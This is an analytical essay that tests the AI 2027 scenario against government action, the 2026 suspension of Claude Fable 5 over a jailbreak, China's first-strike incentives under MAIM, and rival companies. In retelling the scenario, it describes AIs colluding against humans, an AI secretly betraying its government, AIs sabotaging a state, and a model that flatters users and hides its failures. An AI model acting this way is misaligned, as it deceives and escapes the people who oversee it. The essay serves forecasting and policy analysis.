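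The president might also want control for himself. In a footnote to the slowdown ending, the AI Futures Project imagines a president reasoning that nobody voted for OpenBrain's chief executive, that the AIs get smarter with every delay, and that he should start with an executive order to reassert democratic authority. Critics would predict this deviation, and the project's reasons why nobody carries it out are rather fragile. In its account, some of the people who could seize power aren't sociopaths. Others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, or don't want to deceive the safety researchers who are trying to save their lives. The most power-hungry decide to wait for a better opportunity. These reasons apply to a secret plot to make the AIs loyal to one man, but a president could put the company under federal management without such a plot, by issuing an open order and defending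 it publicly.

### Voters, Congress and the courts

In the story, OpenBrain stays on good terms with the White House because, by early 2027, basically no other body can stop the company. In another footnote, the AI Futures Project dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president. It adds that a friendly White House can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps hold back OpenBrain's competitors.

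OpenBrain's unpopularity gives politicians a reason to attack it only if voters care enough. In October 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the slowdown ending, that share puts AI at the top of Gallup's poll on the question for the first time, a year before a presidential election. The president has less reason to worry, since his vice-president is the one running in 2028. In the same ending, the vice-president campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence, which suggests that the party would have liked to restrain the company sooner.

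Members of Congress have more to gain from acting than the president does. Once the memo leaks, they issue subpoenas, and many of them, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. In the race ending, nothing comes of this. The leak happens in October, and December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. Two months is very little time to pass a law over a president's objections. In the slowdown ending, Congress does pass Covid-style payments for displaced workers, but those are much easier to pass than a law that stops an industry.

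The objection is stronger if Congress starts acting earlier. *AI 2027*'s chapter on late 2026 covers the stock market, jobs and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but not the congressional elections that November. Candidates could have campaigned against AI then, and a new Congress would have had most of 2027 to legislate. Kokotajlo has partly accepted this point about *AI 2040*, naming the near absence of American regulation before the deal as a possible regret. That absence matters more in *AI 2027*, where no later deal makes up for it.

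In AI 2027, the courts can't stop OpenBrain, but the AI Futures Project expects that seizing the rival companies' data centres would be a huge political and legal nightmare if their chief executives resisted. The slowdown ending avoids this by having the executives agree not to sue, in return for places in the merged company. The courts could be weak against OpenBrain and still obstruct a seizure, because companies are much better placed to use the law against the government than anyone is to use it against them. A company that loses its data centres knows what it has lost and can pay lawyers to get it back. The public doesn't know about Agent-4 until October, and even afterwards it would be hard for anyone to show a judge a specific injury.

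### A story without accidents

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, likes the scenario and shares much of its pessimism. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which presents his views and not the institute's, he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He compares the forecasters' step-by-step method to the plan for a building project, which is usually too optimistic because it leaves no room for accidents. Over the next 30 months, Trump might put extreme tariffs on AI chips, terrorists might carry out a major attack, China might invade Taiwan, Congress might pass drastic regulations, or the police might discover that an important chief executive is a criminal. A few surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, could speed AI up, but Harms thinks others could slow it down much more.

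He admits that the forecasters could not have fixed this by adding a shock. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every month has a 5% chance of an event big enough to redirect AI policy. The chance of getting through 30 months without one is then

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

A story with no shocks is still more likely than one with any particular shock in any particular month. But there is a 79% chance of at least one shock, and nobody can know in advance what it will be. One of the scenario's creators seems to have left shocks out on purpose. *Review: AI 2027* quotes him describing this as a conservative position in which "the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing".

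Harms expects a bumpier story than AI 2027, but not a more assertive government. He expects officials to show less concern for safety than they do in the scenario, and to do less "waking up". He doesn't believe AI would be Trump's second priority in February 2027, though it might be the Defense Department's, and he expects that Trump still won't understand it properly in May. He also rejects the picture of a president who defers to his advisers and leaves the leading company alone, which he considers too sane and predictable for Trump, though he finds it quite plausible that Trump would do nothing.

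Harms can also imagine the opposite, where reports that China had taken the lead might prompt the White House to force the laboratories to work together by October 2027, effectively nationalising them. He also considers an oversight committee plausible, and agrees that employees' loyalty to their companies would be a major obstacle to merging them. His criticism therefore implies that a more negligent or more aggressive government is likelier than the scenario suggests, and a steady, well-briefed one less likely.

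### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Alexander made a more specific prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (April 2025). He expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioweapons did, because AI was improving especially fast at coding and a hacker needs no laboratory. He thought governments would face intense pressure to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare. He expected them to stop short of full nationalisation and treat the companies like uranium miners and Middle Eastern fertiliser factories, which stay in business while governments closely monitor who gets their products.

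A test came in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the government ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and to the more powerful Mythos 5. The order came from the Commerce Department, although the headline of the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* attributes it to the White House. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, which Anthropic received on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) also reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

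The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

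According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in this case Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and common to other companies' models, and complained that officials had not given it detailed written support for the government's position. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

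In July 2026 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that *AI 2027* had predicted "something like the fight over Fable". His footnote quotes his own takeaways post rather than the scenario, and he had described that post as his opinions alone. The post deserves the credit, because it correctly predicted that hacking would bring the government in and that officials would control access without taking ownership. In the scenario, by contrast, the Defense Department sees Agent-2's hacking mainly as an advantage for America, and nobody in the government stops OpenBrain from releasing a model.

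The contrast is sharpest in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. A week earlier, outside testers had found that a retrained version could guide amateurs in making a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists with the model weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation, yet the release goes ahead. AI 2027 does describe the model as extremely resistant to jailbreaks, so the concern that led to the Fable order would not have arisen. But officials willing to pull a model over a flaw that its maker called minor might not have taken OpenBrain's word that Agent-3-mini had no such flaw.

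The suspension therefore supports the critics on timing and on the government's willingness to confront a company. It came eight months before the scenario's cabinet first discusses nationalisation, and it hurt a leading American developer during a race with China. It also shows that a president can stop a model without the Defense Production Act or a legal nightmare, because a letter from a cabinet secretary was enough. The scenario did well on other points. The executive branch acted alone, without a new law or a court ruling, as one would expect from OpenBrain's view of Washington. The government also gave the model back without taking over the research.

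The administration's motives are unclear, which limits what anyone can infer from the episode. Just Security notes speculation that the administration was singling Anthropic out. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, in February according to Just Security and in March according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). If officials were punishing a company they disliked, OpenBrain might have avoided the same treatment, because in the story it carefully cultivates the president.

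Fable 5 was also a public product, and officials could react to a jailbreak because people outside the company could use the model. Agent-4, by contrast, never leaves OpenBrain's data centres. Harms doubts that real companies could keep such a model secret for long, because they need to release models to attract talent and investors, and their staff love to talk about success. Fable's release fits his view. But if he is wrong about later models, Washington's quick reaction in June 2026 is weak evidence of how it would handle a danger it had heard about only from the company.

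### Voluntary rules and weak laws

Ten days before the Fable letter, the administration was still relying on cooperation. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* links the order to Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed officials. Officials and Anthropic first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts soon realised that other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar systems or soon would. Part of the order therefore dealt with defence. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) lists a July deadline for the Department of Homeland Security to plan how to protect federal computer systems and get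 the latest models to hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

This is close to how the government behaves in *AI 2027*, where it treats the companies as partners and their models as tools for national security. The sudden change on 12 June is closer to what Harms expected. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the administration was hard to predict because of a loss of talent and because it was ready to change course whenever the president's views shifted. Such a government might refuse to nationalise OpenBrain in February and then do it in March.

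The companies have been involved in policy discussions throughout. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays a *New York Times* report that officials were discussing a working group of technology executives and government officials to examine possible oversight procedures. Senior officials have also reportedly talked about the government acquiring shares in the big AI companies, and Transformer adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of giving it some voluntarily. Shares would give Washington some influence over the companies, but also income from their success, which might make it less willing to slow them down. The scenario doesn't include government shareholding.

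The scenario's low expectations of Congress look about right, since Congress has so far done more to study advanced AI than to restrain it. According to Lawfare, the annual defence act created a steering committee of senior defence officials to forecast AI development, including AGI, and assess what America's adversaries are doing. *Transformer* reported on a broader AI bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, but doubted in its headline that the bill would get far.

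State legislatures have been more active, but their laws would barely constrain OpenBrain. The critical commentary *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* argues that California's SB 53 makes developers describe their approach to safety but not prove that it works. The law requires no third-party audits and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. OpenBrain, with revenue of $35 billion in 2026, takes in that much about every 15 minutes. The same commentary claims that lawmakers weakened New York's RAISE Act in a similar way. Platformer reports that the administration pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their own AI bills. The AI Futures Project had listed help against state laws as one reason for OpenBrain to stay friendly with the White House, and the administration's pressure on these states strongly supports that reasoning.

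In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives the government less power than it has in *AI 2027*, where officials have votes on the Oversight Committee. It leaves the companies in charge, as the scenario predicted, but Trump has shown that he can override them at a few hours' notice.

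The next day, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. No regulator in *AI 2027* opens a similar investigation, so the critics were right that agencies have their own reasons to get involved. But such an investigation can take years, and a company can keep training models while it hands over documents.

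## Would China let itself lose without striking first, as in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, officials in Washington excuse almost every risk they take with OpenBrain by pointing to China. Yet China only steals a model, hacks and asks for a treaty. It never goes to war, even after its leader understands that an American victory could end Communist Party rule. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival facing defeat in the race Aschenbrenner describes has good reason to attack first, and their warning applies to *AI 2027* too.

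### Chips, spies and a treaty offer

In AI 2027, China starts with too few chips. In mid-2026 it has 12% of the world's AI computing power, from a mixture of smuggled Taiwanese chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies, but he now pools their resources under DeepCent. China builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, the largest in the world, with a huge data centre and secure housing for researchers. DeepCent's group soon has almost half of the country's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

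China's boldest act is stealing Agent-2 in February 2027. Within a month or two, the stolen model helps DeepCent run its mismatched chips almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already cut the zone off from outside networks and divided it internally. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan as a signal, but neither uses them.

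By August China has 10% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind. Its AIs make its research on algorithms 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's AIs make its research 25 times faster. If both speeds held, the American lead would grow by 15 months of ordinary research each month.

China also loses its last spy at OpenBrain. By then Beijing has received details of Agent-3's design and capabilities and the plans for Agent-4, so Chinese leaders know roughly what to expect. They also know they will have to train their own models from now on. Doves want to try harder to steal the next model, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Chinese diplomats approach the Americans about an arms control treaty,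 without success.

In AI 2027, the White House wants a plan for attacking Chinese data centres, but the scenario mentions no Chinese plan to attack American ones. This is odd, because the losing side has more to gain from such an attack than the winning side.

### China in the two endings

If OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind by November. The General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let America easily bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of the AIs themselves. He offers unprecedented concessions, but the US president turns them down. AI 2027 then follows Agent-5, OpenBrain's newest model, through American politics and does not describe what the General Secretary does next.

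When the scenario returns to China in 2028, China's AI has reached an agreement with Agent-5 against the humans of both countries, and each AI is urging its country's generals to build weapons faster. A year later the two governments make a peace deal that the AIs have designed for their own benefit. After the president rejects their offer, China's human leaders therefore have perhaps two or three months in which they could choose war for their own reasons.

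China has more time in the ending where OpenBrain slows down. By December 2027, OpenBrain has used up its lead and the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but America has five times as much computing power after merging its companies' projects. China's brilliant engineers can no longer make up for its shortage of chips, because AIs now do all the research on both sides. China fears that America will build an insurmountable lead, so it wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. The AI Futures Project adds that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway.

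Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments do nothing. Neither wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts technical checks to guarantee the other's honesty. These are good reasons for a treaty to fail, but they don't explain why China stays at peace afterwards.

By February 2028, American cyberattacks and the effort of defending against them are slowing China's progress by 40%, and China is making vague threats of war. The president's AI warns him that a race for total victory might provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. He chooses to race anyway, hoping that China won't fight or that the two sides can make a deal before a war goes nuclear. China doesn't attack. In July, DeepCent's AI secretly betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources of space. Around 2030, China's AIs sabotage the Communist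 Party's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup removes the party from power.

Waiting therefore ends badly for the General Secretary whether or not OpenBrain slows down. If it does, his party loses power, and if it doesn't, he dies with everyone else.

### What could China have done instead?

When *AI 2027* came out, Scott Alexander raised this problem in his takeaways post for Astral Codex Ten. He asked what Russia should do if it heard that America would have nuclear weapons the next year and was willing to use them. Russia could surrender or try a desperate gambit to destroy the American programme. He thought true superintelligence would give its owner the same kind of advantage. If America were on track to get it three months before China, China might have to choose between giving up and doing "something dramatic". His tentative example was an attack on American data centres.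 At best, he added, the danger would give the two countries an opportunity for a deal, and he left readers to decide how likely that was.

Alexander was speaking only for himself, but the rest of the team clearly knew of the option too. When China considers war in AI 2027, a footnote cites a report that partly applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to AGI. But the scenario never explains why China decides not to fight, although the AI Futures Project later asked others to make such reasons explicit.

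Whether China could have gained by striking first depends on the kind of attack. In AI 2027, each side is already hacking the other in December 2027, and the AI Futures Project estimates that American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%. OpenBrain is slowed less. Even at 25%, delaying a project by six months would take two years of attacks, and in the slowdown ending superintelligence arrives in April 2028.

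A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would do more damage, but only if China acted early, because it would stop new chips from reaching America without switching off the ones already there. In the story, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly doubles each year, so by mid-2027 about half of it is less than a year old. A successful blockade in mid-2026 could have kept much of that half from OpenBrain. By August 2027, AIs are improving algorithms so quickly that OpenBrain could probably reach superintelligence with the chips it has. A blockade that December would leave America's advantage at about five to one. But in mid-2026, when a blockade would help China most, the General Secretary has only just begun to take AI seriously.

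An attack on the data centres would work much faster, but China is badly placed to start one. OpenBrain's campuses are spread across the United States, while China has 60% of its AI computing power in a single zone, so American retaliation could destroy most of China's own project. China might accept that loss if it only wanted to stop the United States, but it would not if it still hoped to win the race.

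### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to turn to sabotage much more readily than China does in *AI 2027*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing for dominance threatens every other state whether or not it keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals survive only as long as it lets them.

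States that want to survive may therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the certainty of retaliation that many strategists credit with preventing nuclear war. The threat in MAIM is smaller, because the attacker has to ruin only an AI project, not a country. The three think such projects are relatively easy to sabotage and argue that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position.

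A state could begin by covertly sabotaging a rival's training runs and, if that failed, physically attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could be a stable form of deterrence, but that it would need maintenance. They want states to explain clearly in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

How much China should fear American superintelligence depends on the kind of advantage it would bring. With what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, a state could cripple a rival's infrastructure or outclass its drones, but the rival could still use its nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake. A strategic monopoly would remove that nuclear deterrent too. China has much more reason to risk war over a strategic monopoly, but it may be unable to tell in advance which advantage the Americans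 are about to get.

In *AI 2027*, Washington does nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires. It tightens OpenBrain's security until China has no spy left there, and nobody in the story finds out exactly what would make China fight. Washington has an obvious reason to improve security, since China has already stolen one model. But doing so also removes China's easiest ways to keep up or to reassure itself about American progress, which makes attacking Taiwan or launching missiles look more attractive.

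Much of the criticism of MAIM has concerned its differences from MAD, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can name the day an AI project becomes a mortal threat. Hendrycks and a co-author, Khoja, replied that the analogy was loose and that the argument for MAIM stands without it. They are right that MAIM needn't resemble MAD in every way, but a state still has to decide when to attack, and their reply, as Delaney reports it, doesn't make that decision easier.

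Delaney reduces the argument to three claims. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he puts the chance at about 60% that it will attack and delay American AI development by at least six months. If China attacks, he thinks America is about 60% likely to back down rather than risk a world war.

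### Would Beijing see it coming?

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party has fallen or China is no longer a great power. He thinks Chinese leaders will probably come to expect such a loss because an intelligence explosion could turn a small American lead into a decisive one. An American AI that escaped control would be just as bad for them. China also has capable spies, and American laboratories probably can't hide their technical progress from it.

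The main reason to doubt that China would strike first is its nuclear arsenal. Even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable it, because China can keep its command systems off every network. An attack on the launchers would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive. If China's leaders trust those warheads to protect them, they can accept losing the race.

Delaney's 70% also covers whether China would notice in time. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give it enough warning. China might find out too late if the explosion were faster, and America might never get far enough ahead to be dangerous if it were slower. He also reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Good spies would not remove that scepticism, because it is much easier to find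 out what a laboratory has built than to predict how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power.

But ignorance can't explain much of China's patience in *AI 2027*. The General Secretary has excellent information until August, and by November he understands that the Americans could soon remove him.

### Would it dare?

Delaney ranks the possible attacks from least to most severe. Cyberattacks come first, followed by deniable sabotage, the assassination of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies. The most severe are tactical nuclear strikes on AI sites and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the most severe methods.

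China may not be able to limit an attack on America to conventional weapons. Delaney notes that if China used its present long-range missiles, the Americans apparently couldn't know that the attack was non-nuclear. They would have to guess what the incoming missiles carried. This might explain why the Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* discuss Taiwan and theft but not an attack on American data centres, although the AI Futures Project does not make this argument.

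China has a strong reason to act boldly, since an American promise to leave it alone would be as hard to enforce as the one in Aschenbrenner's deal. As a remedy, Delaney suggests that America could write into the rules for its AIs that they must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to believe that the rule was in the models, and in *AI 2027* even the developers can't be sure what their training has taught the models.

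A government may also hold back because it expects to keep up. As long as China can steal or copy American models, it may never fall far enough behind to need a war. This explains its patience well in early 2027, when it has just stolen Agent-2, and perhaps in December of the slowdown ending, when the two sides' AIs are equal. It doesn't explain China's restraint in November of the race ending or February 2028 of the slowdown ending, when America is pulling ahead and better security has made theft much harder.

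The absence of a clear line helps America too. America can add data centres and enlarge training runs in steps too small to seem worth a war, and China's leaders may never agree that it is time to strike. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew that no country would shoot.

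Finally, a missile attack on another great power's civilian AI projects would be far outside normal behaviour between states. Cyberattacks are no longer so unusual, which may be why China uses them in *AI 2027* and goes no further. But norms can change quickly, and Delaney points out that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

The same arguments apply to Russia, which may have even more reason to attack because, unlike China, it has no other way to compete in AI. In the slowdown ending, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028, but none follow.

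Multiplying Delaney's first two figures gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42.$$

On these numbers, a forecaster in 2025 should expect China not to mount an effective attack, and *AI 2027* depicts the more likely outcome. But by November 2027 the General Secretary already fears that America could remove him. If that meets Delaney's first condition, the probability of an effective attack rises to 60%, and the AI Futures Project has chosen the less likely outcome. These are one researcher's rough judgements, and a six-month delay is a demanding standard in a story that moves so fast. Still, the objection is considerably stronger if China already understands its position.

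### Would the threat work?

An attack would help China only if America then slowed down. Delaney expects most Americans to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. He also thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on America's. American leaders could then say they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than giving in to a threat.

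But hawks might win the argument in Washington, since backing down would look weak. Developers might move their work into hardened underground sites or spread it over many locations, though this would take time and money and might let China catch up. Americans might also think China was bluffing, because it has often issued "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney answers that a state can prove it is serious by escalating gradually. In *AI 2027*, China hacks and makes vague threats but never escalates further, so the president's bet that it won't fight is quite reasonable.

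Delaney multiplies his three figures and gets a probability of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. The claims affect one another, as he acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects America to hit back hard. His figures also have an implication that he does not spell out. The chance that China attacks effectively and America refuses to back down is

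$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.17.$$

MAIM would restrain America about one time in four and lead to an open confrontation between two nuclear powers about one time in six.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM describes how states will behave and is also worth maintaining. Delaney thinks its value depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without the extra time MAIM would provide, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want remote data centres and security that is good but not perfect, so that rivals can monitor and disrupt a project without bombing it. Hardened data centres and a credible threat of severe retaliation would suit someone who prefers the race. Delaney recommends research on verification in either case, because without verification each country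 would be tempted to restart the race in secret.

### When a strike beats waiting

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that China will lose the race if it does nothing. Let $q$ be its estimate of the chance that losing means disempowerment, $s$ the chance that a strike works, in the sense of removing that danger, and $e$ the chance that a strike leads to a ruinous war. Treat disempowerment and ruinous war as equally bad, with a cost of 1 each. Waiting then has an expected cost of $q$. Striking has an expected cost of $(1-s)q$, because the danger remains if the strike fails, plus $e$. China does better by striking when

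$$(1-s)q + e < q, \quad \text{or} \quad sq > e.$$

Suppose two members of the Politburo agree that a strike has a 40% chance of working ($s = 0.4$) and a 30% chance of starting a ruinous war. One thinks defeat has an even chance of ending Party rule ($q = 0.5$). He should strike only if the risk of war is below 20%, so he will vote to wait. The other is 90% sure that defeat would end Party rule ($q = 0.9$). He should accept any risk below 36%, so he will vote to strike. More intelligence about American data centres would not settle their disagreement unless it changed their minds about what America would do after winning.

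The formula adds the two costs, so it counts a country that suffers both disasters as twice as badly off as one that suffers only one. A leader who thinks he can be ruined only once should accept more risk. If the strike's success and the outbreak of war are independent, the most risk he should accept is about 0.29 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.78 for $q = 0.9$. A very risky strike can seem sensible to a leader who is nearly certain of defeat, because he has little left to lose.

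The assumption that both disasters are equally bad is also questionable. It may be roughly right for a Party leader who would lose everything either way, but it is surely wrong for most Chinese citizens, who would much rather live in a weaker country than die in a nuclear war. If a leader considers war three times as bad as disempowerment, his limit in the original formula falls from 0.36 to 0.12, even when $q$ is 0.9.

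Leaders need much less conviction to justify a milder attack. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance of removing the danger and a 2% chance of starting a ruinous war. It is then worthwhile for anyone who puts $q$ above 0.2. This fits *AI 2027*, where China is willing to hack OpenBrain long before its leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to consider war.

A good moment for a larger attack may never come, because $q$ and $s$ tend to move in opposite directions. In mid-2026 a blockade of Taiwan could seriously harm OpenBrain, but hardly anyone in Beijing thinks the regime is at stake. By late 2027 the General Secretary is frightened, but OpenBrain has most of the chips it needs and American AIs are getting better at cyberwarfare. China could therefore let itself lose without acting irrationally, if it kept judging an attack premature until it was too late for one to work. The AI Futures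 Project could have defended its story this way. However, the argument requires $s$ to fall quickly, and American data centres are no harder to hit with a missile in November 2027 than in August.

### What Beijing believes

There is little public evidence about how Chinese leaders would estimate $q$. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the belief that whoever reaches AGI wins particularly to American policymakers and think tanks. In the first days after *AI 2027* appeared, many Chinese reports about it focused on the technical forecasts and left out DeepCent and the race with America. Chinese editors may have had political reasons to avoid the subject, so the omission is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for Nvidia's chips is better evidence that it isn't yet afraid of losing.

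If so, China's estimate of $q$ is probably low today, and its patience in the early part of *AI 2027* is believable. But the estimate could rise quickly. American warnings might raise it, as Hanania feared, and the General Secretary in *AI 2027* goes from distrusting software companies to fearing regime change in less than 18 months.

The history of preventive strikes suggests that China would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Alexander adds that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947. America carried out none of these attacks, although it was far stronger than its rivals. In *AI 2027*, China would have to attack a country with a much larger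 nuclear arsenal than its own.

But the precedents are less reassuring because America had less to fear from doing nothing. It would lose its nuclear monopoly or see another rival get the bomb, and it could expect to survive either. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary fears that he won't survive.

Iran reportedly attacked Amazon data centres in March 2026, so commercial data centres can already be targets in conflicts between states. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and attacking a company's buildings is a much smaller step than attacking the American mainland to stop a training run. Delaney thinks such an attack would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. That makes the invasion China is preparing in the scenario's December 2027 more dangerous than the AI Futures Project's passing mention of it suggests.

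## Would rival companies and employees stand aside, as in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders justify their haste by pointing to China, but they are also racing several American companies that together own more chips than OpenBrain does. OpenBrain's researchers could expose the project or quit. Yet neither the rivals nor the researchers have much effect on the story until October 2027.

### Late lobbying and a late leak

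AI 2027 places the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Early in 2026 several competitors match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model, and OpenBrain responds by releasing the better Agent-1. Late that year they seem to be catching up again, until OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. OpenBrain then keeps its best models to itself, so outsiders can no longer see how far ahead it is. By July 2027 the trailing companies' new AIs only come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They realise they are losing and start lobbying, too late to sway the president. In the slowdown ending they give in and join OpenBrain.

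OpenBrain's staff are just as ineffective. In May 2027 the company pushes out safety sympathisers who it fears might blow the whistle, and it can spare them because AIs already do so much of the work. In September the remaining safety researchers ask to suspend use of Agent-4, but their evidence is circumstantial, and the public learns of their concerns only when someone leaks their memo in October. OpenBrain's employees protest together only once, to keep their chief executive.

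### What the rivals could have done

The trailing companies could have tried harder to learn OpenBrain's secrets. In May 2027, OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and live with housemates from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. AI 2027 treats this mainly as a security problem with China, but the housemates work for American competitors, which could pick up the same secrets or hire the people who know them. An engineer who could explain the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 would be very valuable to a company six months behind.

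Poaching OpenBrain's employees would have helped rivals most before the summer of 2027. By June, OpenBrain is making about a year of algorithmic progress every month, so what a recruit knows soon goes out of date. OpenBrain's lead of several months is therefore believable late in 2027, but *AI 2027* doesn't explain well why the lead lasted until then.

The rivals could also have merged with one another. The government calculates that adding their data centres to OpenBrain's would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, so the rivals must have about 30% between them. A merger in early 2027 would therefore have created a project with more computing power than OpenBrain. Their executives would have found it hard to agree on who was in charge, but a company that expects to lose everything should be willing to accept a minority share in a possible winner.

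The rival companies' late lobbying is easier to defend. In late 2026 they thought they were catching up, and strict rules would have slowed them down too. They had a reason to want regulation only once they knew they were losing, and OpenBrain's secrecy kept them from learning this sooner.

### What the staff could have done

Employees can stop a project only while it depends on them. The AI Futures Project estimates that in June 2027, OpenBrain's research would slow by 50% if all its human researchers disappeared. By then AIs are making algorithmic progress ten times faster, so after a complete walkout OpenBrain would still progress about five times as fast as it would without AI. By September its human researchers can barely follow the work. A strike in early 2026, when AI sped up progress by only 50%, would have slowed OpenBrain far more, but nobody had yet seen anything frightening enough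 to strike over.

One person is enough for a leak, even if the company no longer needs that person's labour. The people OpenBrain fires in May are obvious candidates. They know about Agent-3, they have already lost their jobs, and the company fired them because it expected them to talk. But they may fear prosecution, and they have no proof of a plot, since Agent-3 flatters its users and hides its failures but isn't scheming against anyone. The alarming evidence about Agent-4 appears in September and takes only weeks to reach the press.

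It is harder to believe that nobody would reveal how capable the secret models were. If a former employee had said in May that OpenBrain had fully automated its coding, Congress and the rival companies would have had five more months to react.

### Three to six serious projects

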